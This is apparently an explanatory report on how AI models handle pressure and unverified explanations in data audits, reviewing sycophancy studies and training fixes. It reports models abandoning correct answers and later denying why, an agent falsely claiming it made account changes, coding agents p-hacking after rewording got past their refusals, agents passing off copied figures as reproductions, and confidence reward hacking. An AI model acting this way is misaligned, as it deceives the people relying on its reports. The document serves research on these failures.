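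Anthropic asks Claude to follow an operator's odd or restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one. A new employee would usually do the same for a manager. But the more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give the operator. According to Lawfare, the values in Claude's constitution take precedence over any other instructions or policies from Anthropic or a user.

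This presumption works well for instructions. A lender that says "Don't describe our fraud system in the report" doesn't need to give a reason. The lender's factual claims shouldn't get the same trust, because a legitimate reason for keeping the alerts secret isn't evidence that they explain the gap. The constitution's honesty standards support this distinction, since Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes and to express no more confidence than it has. A model that thought the lender's explanation was 54% likely would break both standards if it wrote that fraud alerts explained the gap.

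OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), tells models to obey developers unless a rule from a higher level of authority overrides the instruction, so a developer generally doesn't have to give a reason. OpenAI gives developers "broad latitude" because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business to competitors. That argument is weak for an audit, because the applicants in B are not users of the model.

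OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Several of the revised passages bear on the fraud alerts:

- **Honesty:** Models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).
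- **Flattery:** A model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports.
- **Statements and inferences:** A model should separate what a user said from what it inferred. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one with changed bank details.

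The last of these fits the audit closely. The model can report that the lender says alerts explain the gap, but it does not yet have grounds to infer that they do.

OpenAI also warns against too little deference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model should raise relevant considerations and leave the decision to the person. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that if the company trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. So a model could tell the lender that a regulator may ask for the fraud totals, but it should not widen the audit on its own just because it thinks society would benefit.

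OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions as well as their instructions. This can give an auditor a reason to keep a finding. A lender that commissioned an audit presumably wanted to learn about its disparities, even if the manager who reads the result would prefer a shorter report.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules lead to much the same behaviour when the lender offers an explanation, but the behaviour could differ if the lender orders the model to leave the finding out. Under Anthropic's rule, the possible harm to B's applicants is itself a reason for the model to trust the instruction less. Under OpenAI's, the model would check whether the omission breaks a higher-level rule, such as one on honesty or harm, and the answer might depend on whether the shortened report would mislead its readers. Written rules also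 describe only how models are meant to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Wording for an unchecked explanation

When an explanation is plausible but unchecked, the auditor could write:

> The lender approved 72% of applicants in group A and 52% in group B. It attributes the difference to alerts from its fraud system, which is plausible, but we have not seen the alerts or tested this explanation. We therefore still report the difference as unexplained, and have asked how many applicants in each group had alerts and what the refusal rates were with and without an alert.

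This wording is fair to the lender's explanation, and "attributes" avoids the hint of disbelief in "claims" or "alleges". The lender can also see exactly what would change the result. The auditor should leave out the 54%, since a probability based on invented rates would look like a measurement.

If the fraud team then supplies totals like the ones above, the auditor can report that alerts account for the 20 points. The auditor would still need to ask why the system flagged 70% of B's applicants and only 20% of A's.

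## Do current models tell sound explanations from pressure?

An auditor should give a little weight to the lender's unsupported claim, much more if totals confirm it, and no extra weight if the lender only repeats it more firmly. Several experiments from 2026 tested how language models respond when a user disputes an answer or wants a particular result.

### Hits and false alarms

It isn't enough to count how often a model backs down. A model that never does so would get a perfect score in a test where the user is always wrong, but it would also keep its finding after the lender had shown that the July rule change explained everything. Researchers therefore have to challenge a model both when it is right and when it is wrong, and measure two rates:

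- **Hit rate (*H*):** how often the model gives way to a correct challenge.
- **False-alarm rate (*F*):** how often it gives way to an incorrect one.

A false alarm means the model gave way without good reason. Most hits are justified updates, although a model can also give way to a correct challenge for a bad reason.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, turns these rates into two other numbers:

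*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that each challenge leaves the model with some conviction that the user is right. This conviction follows a bell curve, which is further to the right for correct challenges than for incorrect ones. Discernment, *d*′, is the distance between the two peaks. The model gives way whenever its conviction passes a threshold, and *c* is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative *c* means the model gives way readily.

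Suppose one auditor accepts 90% of sound explanations and 60% of unsound ones, while another accepts 61% and 23%. Both have a *d*′ of about 1.0, so they are about equally good at telling the two kinds apart. They differ mainly in *c*, which is −0.77 for the first and 0.23 for the second. If a bank replaced the first auditor with the second, it would have far fewer mistaken withdrawals, but its auditor would reject 39% of sound explanations instead of 10%.

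### Seven models under challenge

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured both rates in seven models from four companies. They asked each model questions on subjects such as law, health, graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and kept only those it answered the same way four times. This left each model with up to 150 questions it consistently got right and up to 150 it consistently got wrong.

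A simulated user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and correct if it had been wrong. The user never gave a reason. Some messages disagreed or repeated the demand, some claimed expertise, and some named a textbook without saying what it contained. Apart from the choice of textbook, the wording was the same for correct and incorrect challenges, so a model could tell them apart only by working through the question again.

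These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

| Model | Gave way to incorrect challenges (*F*) | Gave way to correct challenges (*H*) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5.3% | 55.5% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.7% | 60.8% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.0% | 87.6% | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66.0% | 87.8% | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.7% | 90.2% | 0.6 | −1.0 |
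| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.0% | 92.0% | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 98.6% | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Llama gave way so often that *d*′ and *c* mean little. When the user only asked it to double-check, it changed 4% of its correct answers, so the pressure must have caused nearly all of the other changes.

The two GPT-6 models were much better than the others at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. If half of all challenges are correct, there is a 90% chance that the user was right when GPT-6 Luna withdraws its answer, but only a 53% chance when DeepSeek-V3.2 does. A withdrawal by DeepSeek is therefore almost no evidence that the challenge was correct. Because of its caution, GPT-6 Luna also failed to adopt the right answer 39% of the time when a self-described expert supplied it.

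### Citations and stronger wording

Five of the seven models were more likely to give way when a challenge named a textbook than when the challenge was plain disagreement. Naming a textbook also made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. DeepSeek gave way to 97% of incorrect challenges and 93% of correct ones. Basta and colleagues named real textbooks in the correct challenges and invented ones in the incorrect challenges, which should, if anything, have made the two easier to tell apart.

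Stronger wording had much less effect. Four people rated how much pressure each message applied. Only Ministral 14B was clearly more likely to give way to higher-rated messages, and the GPT-6 models were less likely to. In almost every combination of model and type of pressure, the model was most likely to give way at the first challenge.

A calm reference to "the March fraud review" may therefore be more likely to mislead an auditor than an angry manager is. The sensible response is to ask what the review found. But the models asked a clarifying question in only 9% of the conversations about a textbook, compared with 22% of those in which the user just repeated the demand. The simulated user never answered these questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking would have improved the models' decisions.

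After each conversation, Basta and colleagues asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually acknowledged that it had. Ministral 8B denied this in 30% of cases where it had abandoned a correct answer, and Ministral 14B in 16%. Human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify these replies, so the figures are rough. Still, a reader shouldn't rely on a model's account of why it withdrew a finding when the conversation is available.

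### Answers and actions

The same models behaved very differently as customer-support agents. In this second study, the agent's policy allowed it to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed that verification had succeeded. Simulated users claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed with them, or repeated the request.

Five models never made an unverified change in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. They included DeepSeek and Llama, which had abandoned most of their correct answers in the first study. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, made 58 unverified changes in scenarios that it handled correctly without pressure, 45 of them after the user claimed authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in another 20% it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

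The policy probably helped because it named the evidence the agent needed, and the system message reported whether that evidence existed. A bank could give its auditor a similar rule, such as withdrawing a finding only if the file contains the adjusted comparison. That would stop the auditor from dropping a finding on the lender's word alone, but it could still accept a comparison that adjusts for the loan officers' ratings, because no system message reports whether a variable is tainted. Basta and colleagues also tested only one kind of request, so other rules may be harder for models to follow.

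### An instruction to revise only on evidence

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve three of the models with a written instruction. It told the model to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check its answer, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. If the user gave no reason, the model was to ask for one. When the user claimed expertise, the instruction had these effects:

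| Model | Gave way to incorrect challenges | Gave way to correct challenges | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% → 1% | 61% → 32% | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% → 11% | 99% → 38% | Unreliable → 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% → 78% | 88% → 87% | 0.8 → 0.3 |

GPT-6 Luna became less likely to change its answer whether the user was right or wrong, and its discernment did not improve significantly. Ministral 3B accepted more incorrect challenges than before under some kinds of pressure. Only Llama's discernment improved significantly, and part of that gain came from leaving a starting point where *d*′ is hard to measure. When users claimed expertise, a one-line warning not to simply agree with them worked about as well for Llama as the longer instruction. The longer instruction worked better when users gave citations, with a *d*′ of 1.2 compared with 0.3 for the warning.

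With the instruction, Llama stopped accepting most correct challenges, as the second column shows. Reporting only the first column would make the instruction look very successful for Llama.

One clause of the instruction told the model to accept facts that only the user could know about their own situation. This is reasonable when someone is describing their symptoms, but the clause also covers the lender's fraud alerts. A bank that copied the instruction would be telling its auditor to accept the claim that most needs checking.

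### Estimates and verdicts

Quiz questions have short answers, but a model analysing data has to produce estimates and then state what they mean. Pressure can affect either step.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated the two. They tested Claude Code and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that write and run their own code. Each agent completed 20 independent runs analyzing whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data from an earlier project in which 73 research teams reached widely differing results on the same question.

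In one version of the task, the agents received a neutral request, and in another they were asked to favour results that supported the hypothesis.

| Agent and request | Estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
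| Codex, asked for support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's conclusions almost completely reversed, although its estimates changed by no more than chance could explain, while Codex's conclusions barely changed. The share of Codex's estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which Alizadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the request did not steer its analysis. That reading is odd because someone searching for support would also want fewer contrary results. The fall could still be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlapped.

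In a third version, the prompt told the agents that they believed immigration reduced support for social policy, but didn't ask for a particular result. Claude Code then found in favour of the hypothesis in 5 runs and Codex in 4, close to the neutral results. A principal's stated opinion may therefore matter much less than a request to act on it.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans set a rule in advance for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. Under the request for support, only 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

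But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs found support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have found support. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Alizadeh and colleagues describe three runs in which the model loosened its standards, including one where it accepted a result with a *p*-value of 0.10. A written rule seems to offer limited protection if the model writes it after learning which result the principal wants.

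This matters for a disparity report because whether a gap needs explaining is a judgment. A model could correctly report approval rates of 72% and 52%, and no gap among applicants who asked for the same amount, but say in its summary that it found no disparity of concern. Someone who reran the code would get the same figures and might approve the report despite its misleading summary. A reviewer therefore has to check both the figures and whether the summary matches them.

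It would also help if someone other than the model set the decision rule before the lender offered any explanation. In the lending case, for example, the rule could be to keep the finding if more than 4 points of the gap remain after adjusting for a legitimate factor, which would allow for sampling error. The auditor would still have to judge which factors are legitimate, so the rule would only partly limit its ability to reach a convenient conclusion.

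Human analysts have the same weakness to some degree. Among the 73 teams, the share of test results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

### Estimates that move

In another experiment, the reported estimates themselves changed. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) gave 14 models data on prices at 50 hospitals, some of which had merged. The data were invented, so the true effects were known. By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others, an average increase of about 4.2%.

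Each model received one of three requests: to determine the effect of mergers on prices, to show that mergers raised prices, or to show that they did not. A second set of data described shops instead of hospitals but had the same structure. There were 2,160 responses in total.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request also tended to shift the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models shift more because they notice more ways to analyse the data and are better at guessing what the user wants.

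Their measure of this shift divides the fall in a model's estimate by its estimate under the neutral request, then averages the result over the six departments. In three of those departments the true effect was zero, so an accurate model's neutral estimate should be close to zero, and dividing by it can give almost any number. A weak model that finds no effect under the neutral request also has no estimated effect to reduce. The best models also lost the most on a separate nine-point score for method and accuracy, but higher scores have more room to fall. The large shifts in the four leading models are good evidence that capability alone does not protect a model from this kind of pressure, but the evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and stability is weaker.

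These results may conflict less with the Claude Code results than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues examined all the estimates Claude Code produced, an average of 53 per run, while Allen and Peterson recorded the effects each response reported as its answer. If a model calculated several reasonable estimates and presented the most welcome one, it would appear to have changed its verdict in Alizadeh and colleagues' study and its estimate in Allen and Peterson's. The lending auditor faces the same choice when deciding whether to lead with the 20-point gap or the adjusted one.

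### Requests for significant results

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions to test whether the two agents would search for a statistically significant result where there was little or nothing to find. The agents analysed data from four published political science studies with effects at or near zero, according to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026). Across sessions, Asher and colleagues varied how they described the research in their requests and how hard they pressed for a significant result.

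Both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary requests and refused direct requests for significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. But they complied with a reworded request, searching systematically through different versions of the analysis. The results were more inflated in studies whose design left more choices to the analyst.

That last result is discouraging for disparity audits, which involve many choices. An auditor has to decide which applications to include, how to group the loan products, what period to cover and which factors to adjust for. Each choice can change the size of the gap, and more than one option may be defensible.

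### Recognising that a check is impossible

Sometimes the correct answer is that nobody can confirm a result from the available material. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, included some such cases in a companion study. They gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code from 54 published papers and set them 221 tasks, mostly to reproduce a particular result. Claude Code answered 93.4% correctly and Codex 62.1%. Codex often failed because it could not get the original code to run.

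In ten of the tasks, essential data or code was missing, and the agent was supposed to say so. The agents' accuracy on these ten depended on what else they could see:

| Material and request | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code only | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the published paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, with a request to match the paper's results | 70.0% | 60.0% |

When the agents went wrong, they generally copied numbers from the paper and presented them as their own reproduced results. Alizadeh and colleagues take the last row as evidence that pressure to confirm a result makes an agent less able to admit that it can't. This is plausible for Codex, but Claude Code did slightly better with the request than without it, so its errors seem to come from having seen the published answer. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts, so one more error would lower it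 by 3.3 points.

An auditor would face much the same situation with the fraud alerts as in these ten tasks. If the lender attached an internal memo attributing all 20 points to the alerts but did not provide the alerts themselves, a model that behaved like Claude Code in this study might copy the memo's figure into the report as though it had calculated it.

### When the data contain a confounder

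Balani and Panda came closer to testing how a model handles a rival explanation. They gave a language model a summary of results from an invented study and varied both the results and the request. One summary described an apparent effect that disappeared after adjusting for a confounder, response length. Others described a real effect, a clear absence of an effect, and a study too small to settle the matter. The request was either neutral or asked for honesty, harsh criticism, or the strongest possible positive reading. A second model judged whether each of the 480 reports was factually right and whether its tone was slanted.

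The model never misreported the confounded result in 120 attempts. Under the demand for harsh criticism, the judge found a slanted tone in 83% of the reports, but their conclusions were still correct. This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the summary gave the adjusted figures and marked the effect as having failed the check in every part of the study. The model did not need to work out whether length was a confounder.

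The results for the real effect are more worrying. All 30 reports described it correctly when the request was neutral, but 29 of 30 wrongly cast doubt on it when the user demanded harsh criticism, for instance by questioning the sample size or calling the effects suspiciously uniform. A lender could make the same demand of an auditor in the name of rigour. Anyone who read only the report would be misled about the effect, even if the model may be excusable for following a request for criticism and nothing else.

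None of these experiments tests how a model responds when the principal offers a factor to explain a disparity finding. In the data-analysis studies, the user expresses a preference before the analysis begins, and in the study by Basta and colleagues, the user disputes an answer without giving a reason. The lender's replies are harder to judge because they give a reason, which may be true and relevant but still insufficient. A model might handle such replies better than bare pressure because it can check the reason, or it might handle them worse, since many models gave way more readily to a textbook's title than to plain disagreement.

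A test built for disparity audits would also need different scoring. Basta and colleagues counted a model as yielding only if it fully adopted the user's answer, which suits questions with one right answer. Explanations of a disparity are often only partly right, so the test would need to score how much the model changed its answer.

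## Can training reduce compliance without making a model stubborn?

With a written instruction to revise only on evidence, GPT-6 Luna accepted fewer incorrect challenges but also fewer correct ones. Training might do better because developers can show a model thousands of cases where it should revise its answer and thousands where it should keep it. But training can cause the same problem if developers reward the model only for keeping its answer.

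### Users and better sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user) is a separate habit from learning from new information. They took multiple-choice questions, added a sentence endorsing one of the answers, and varied who endorsed it.

Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it had a better record of accuracy. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answer made little difference. So on factual questions, the models seem to give the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, rather than simply trying to please the user.

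Shapira and colleagues then compared how often each model adopted a user's suggestion with how often it adopted one from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. In half of the questions, the model had been right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half, the model had been wrong and the suggestion was right.

| Model | Followed the user | Followed the credible source |
|---|---|---|
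| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 in a test that counted only how often a model gives way to users. But it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the suggestions from credible sources, half of which were correct. Sonnet 5 followed almost every suggestion, though its rates for the two sources differed by 20 points, compared with 6 for Opus 5. These averages combine correct and incorrect suggestions, so they don't show which model was better at distinguishing correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

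Attempts to reduce sycophancy had a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues tested two system prompts, one of which told the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. Neither prompt mentioned other sources, but the more a prompt reduced agreement with the user, the more it tended to reduce agreement with credible sources (correlation 0.87). The correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, where they also altered the model's internal activity directly.

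The prompts had almost no effect on one kind of message, which had the form of an argument but no content, such as a statement that "the relevant principle" pointed to a particular answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to about 90% of these messages, with or without the stricter prompt. When the user merely wished for an answer, the same prompt reduced how often the model gave way from 58% to 19%. Lenders nearly always give a reason in their replies, so a prompt that works against bare insistence may do little for an auditor.

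### Removing 1,000 weights

Correlations like these could arise simply because some models hold all their answers more firmly than others. Shapira and colleagues therefore looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic answer would become if they set the weight to zero:

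score = −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

Here *ℓ* is the loss, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. They averaged the score over 512 examples in which the model had given in to an unsupported user. After excluding the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the 1,000 weights with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million of the eligible weights.

On new questions, Llama's rate of giving way to users fell from 57% to 38%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. The model's scores for reading, factual knowledge and coding changed little.

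The models also became less responsive to correct information from reliable sources, as measured by how far a claim shifts the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of its odds). In Llama, the shift towards a correct answer from a reliable source shrank by 53%, while the shift towards a user's wrong answer shrank by 35%. In Qwen, the figures were 25% and 42%. The procedure therefore reduced useful learning more than sycophancy in Llama, but less in Qwen. The Qwen result is mildly encouraging, because none of the examples used to choose the weights protected learning from sources.

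When Shapira and colleagues repeated the sycophancy selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 70% and 85%, and a selection based on plain factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and accepting reliable claims clearly share some weights, but most of the selected weights differed, so training may be able to separate the two behaviours. The experiment did not test this, since it removed weights without training the models.

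### Training against pressure, for evidence, and for both

Early methods mostly trained models to resist pushback, for example with artificial conversations in which the model kept its original answer when a user disagreed. In 2024 Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal proposed persuasion-balanced training, which used dialogues between models to teach them to resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion. They had already found that training for only one of these made models worse at the other.

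Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, examined the problem in more detail. They asked four small open models questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and algebra, under four conditions:

1. **Baseline:** the model answers with no further message.
2. **Pressure:** the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure.
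3. **Evidence:** the user supplies a reference note that supports the correct answer.
4. **User evidence:** the user gives the same note as a personal opinion, beginning "I think".

The pressure condition measures how often a model abandons a correct answer without new evidence (unsupported yielding). The two evidence conditions measure how often it corrects a wrong answer when the evidence supports the change (warranted updating). Before any extra training, average yielding ranged from 17% for Qwen3-8B to 74% for Llama-3.2-3B. When given a reference note, the models updated between 54% and 64% of the time on average, and every model updated less often when the user presented the note as an opinion.

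Ma and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, a training method that shows a model two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. One version of the training preferred responses that kept a correct answer under pressure. Another preferred responses that corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence. A third combined both sets of examples. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

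| Questions and training | Yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on a user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false claims, against pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| True-or-false claims, for evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| True-or-false claims, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Algebra, against pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Algebra, for evidence | +11.7 | +15.0 | −3.0 |
| Algebra, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
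| Obscure facts, against pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Obscure facts, for evidence | −26.4 | +11.5 | +18.8 |
| Obscure facts, both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

In the first row, training only to stand firm reduced yielding by 33 points but also reduced updating by about 50, which is a concern for anyone training an auditor this way. Training on both kinds of example kept most of the reduction in yielding and avoided the loss in updating. On algebra, however, the combined training made yielding worse. The trade-off is common but not inevitable, since on obscure facts every version of the training improved all three measures.

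The four models and four sets of questions give 16 combinations. Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of them, but in 9 of those 12 at least one kind of updating got worse. The combined training avoided any such trade-off in 9 of the 16. Ma and colleagues counted any decline as a trade-off, and one of the seven failures was a fall of 0.5 points, probably about two questions. Three of the others came from Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least at the start and yielded up to 17.5 points more after the combined training. Some of today's leading models also start with low rates of yielding, so this result is a reason for caution with them. The models in the study had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results, good or bad, may not carry over to larger ones.

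Every reference note supported the correct answer, which is a more serious limitation for an auditor. A model could score perfectly on updating by accepting anything that looks like a reference note, and the combined training would reward it for doing so. Several models in the earlier experiments already gave in more readily when a user merely named a textbook. A lender's internal memo also looks like evidence, so an auditor would also need training examples in which a well-presented document is wrong or irrelevant.

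### A Bayesian target

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) proposed in *BASIL* a way to train a model's response to evidence without knowing the correct answer. They ask the model for several probabilities separately, then use Bayes' rule to check whether the probabilities are consistent.

One of their tasks is to predict how an online conversation will end. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a discussion between two Wikipedia editors will end in a personal attack. It also says that one editor would accuse the other of sabotage in 60% of conversations that end in an attack and 15% of those that don't. If the accusation happens, the probability of an attack should be:

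0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 50%

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the model says 55% when told about the accusation, but 80% when the user adds "I believe the conversation will end with a personal attack". Its error has risen from 5 points to 30. Atwell and colleagues also measure the shift in log-odds, which here is about 1.2. As a control, they attribute the same belief to a third person. If the model shifts more when the belief is the user's own, that is a sign of sycophancy, since both versions contain the same information.

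Two training methods build on this idea. **BayesSFT** selects the 200 examples from each of three tasks where the model's own answers were closest to Bayes' rule. It then trains the model to give those answers whether or not anyone states an opinion. **BayesDPO** shows the model two candidate probabilities and trains it to prefer the one closer to Bayes' rule, such as 55% over 80% in the Wikipedia example.

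Both methods significantly reduced the errors of a Llama model with one billion parameters, with and without a stated opinion. The results for sycophancy were mixed:

| Shift in log-odds | Original model | BayesSFT | BayesDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no opinion to a third person's | −0.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| From a third person's opinion to the user's | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| From no opinion to the user's | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

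BayesSFT almost removed the user's special influence, but the model became much more responsive to other people's opinions. When Atwell and colleagues asked for each probability five times instead of once, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before (0.77 compared with 0.51). BayesDPO reduced the total shift whether they asked once or five times.

Consistency is also a weaker goal than accuracy. A model might estimate that only 10% of lenders without a real explanation would mention fraud alerts, when the true figure is 80%. It could then raise the chance that the lender is innocent from 50% to about 90% after one sentence and still be perfectly consistent. Because the training target is the same with or without the user's opinion, the method also teaches the model to give that opinion no weight. This is nearly right for a lender's unsupported assertion, but not for a specific claim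 from someone who runs the fraud system.

Linlu Qiu and colleagues use a different form of Bayesian teaching, in which they train language models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian model. Atwell and colleagues report that the benefits seem to extend beyond the training task. This method requires someone to calculate the ideal predictions, which a developer can do for invented loan records but not for real ones.

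### Rewarding honest probabilities

Ordinary training for correct answers does not reward an auditor for mentioning its doubts about an explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a guess earns the same reward whether the model states it confidently or cautiously. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that such training will leave models overconfident.

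Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a reward that depends on confidence as well, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a probability, *q*, that the answer is correct. With *C* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = *C* − (*q* − *C*)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a stated probability was from what happened. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the average reward works out as:

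average reward = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, which makes *p*² as large as possible, and stating its real chance of being correct, which makes the second term zero. In the lending case, a model that answers "the alerts explain the gap" earns 0.29 on average if it states 54% confidence, but only 0.08 if it states 100%.

A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities give the best average score. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but the logarithmic score has a flaw when developers add a reward for correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so a model can do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. With natural logarithms, an honest answer at 54% confidence would score −0.15 on average, while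 a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score zero. If the Brier score is used instead, an honest answer never scores below zero on average.

The measured gains can be modest. *SanSi* (2026) compares a related reward with ordinary training on labelled answers, using three runs of each. Stated confidence typically differed from actual accuracy by 7.6 points with the reward and 9.3 points without it, while accuracy was about the same. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, so developers need to check that a higher reward reflects better judgement.

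None of this directly teaches a model to resist a lender. If the training questions contain no pressure, a model can learn to state accurate probabilities and still raise them when someone insists. A developer could apply the same reward after a simulated lender has replied. A model that moved from 54% to 80% because the lender repeated itself would then lose reward, but only 0.07 on average, because the Brier penalty is small for moderate errors. Smaller steps over several messages would each lose even less, which is a reason to score the final probability as well as each change.

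*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by asking models for their confidence in their reasoning as well as in their answer. That distinction would be useful in an audit, because a model can be nearly certain that adjusting for the officers' ratings removes the gap but quite unsure whether the adjustment is legitimate.

### Practising on data with known answers

All of these rewards require training problems with an answer or a Bayesian target. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) produced 8,642 such problems for statistical testing by having a language model write programs that generate invented datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis. Because the program creates the data, the developer knows which analysis is appropriate and what result it gives. Some of the datasets have missing values or impossible entries that a careless analyst would overlook.

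They first trained two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 3,851 worked examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which they wrote and ran their own code. A response earned nothing unless it contained reasoning, code and a readable answer. If it did, 90% of the reward depended on how close the reported *p*-value was to the correct one, and 10% on whether the model drew the right conclusion about statistical significance.

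Miao and colleagues tested the models on 425 tasks from real research and teaching materials in economics, biology and medicine. On the harder tasks, the smaller model reached the right conclusion 63% of the time, up from 38% before training. Under a stricter standard, which also required a *p*-value close to the correct one, it improved from 13% to 31%, matching GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model from March 2026. It scored 25% when trained with reinforcement learning but no worked examples, and 14% when trained on the worked examples alone.

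This is good evidence that practice on invented data can improve analysis of real data, but weaker evidence that it improves judgement. In one run on each task, operational failures (such as code that did not finish) fell from 185 to 36, while errors in choosing a statistical method fell only from 50 to 29. The trained model still failed the strict standard on about half of the tasks, mostly because it specified the analysis badly or mishandled faulty data.

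The training also involved no principal and no disputed explanation. A response with the correct *p*-value and the wrong conclusion would still earn 90% of the reward. That suits a test where the conclusion follows almost automatically from the *p*-value, but not a disparity audit. Claude Code's conclusions could reverse while its estimates barely changed, so an auditor's training should give the conclusion much more weight.

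### Training data for an auditor

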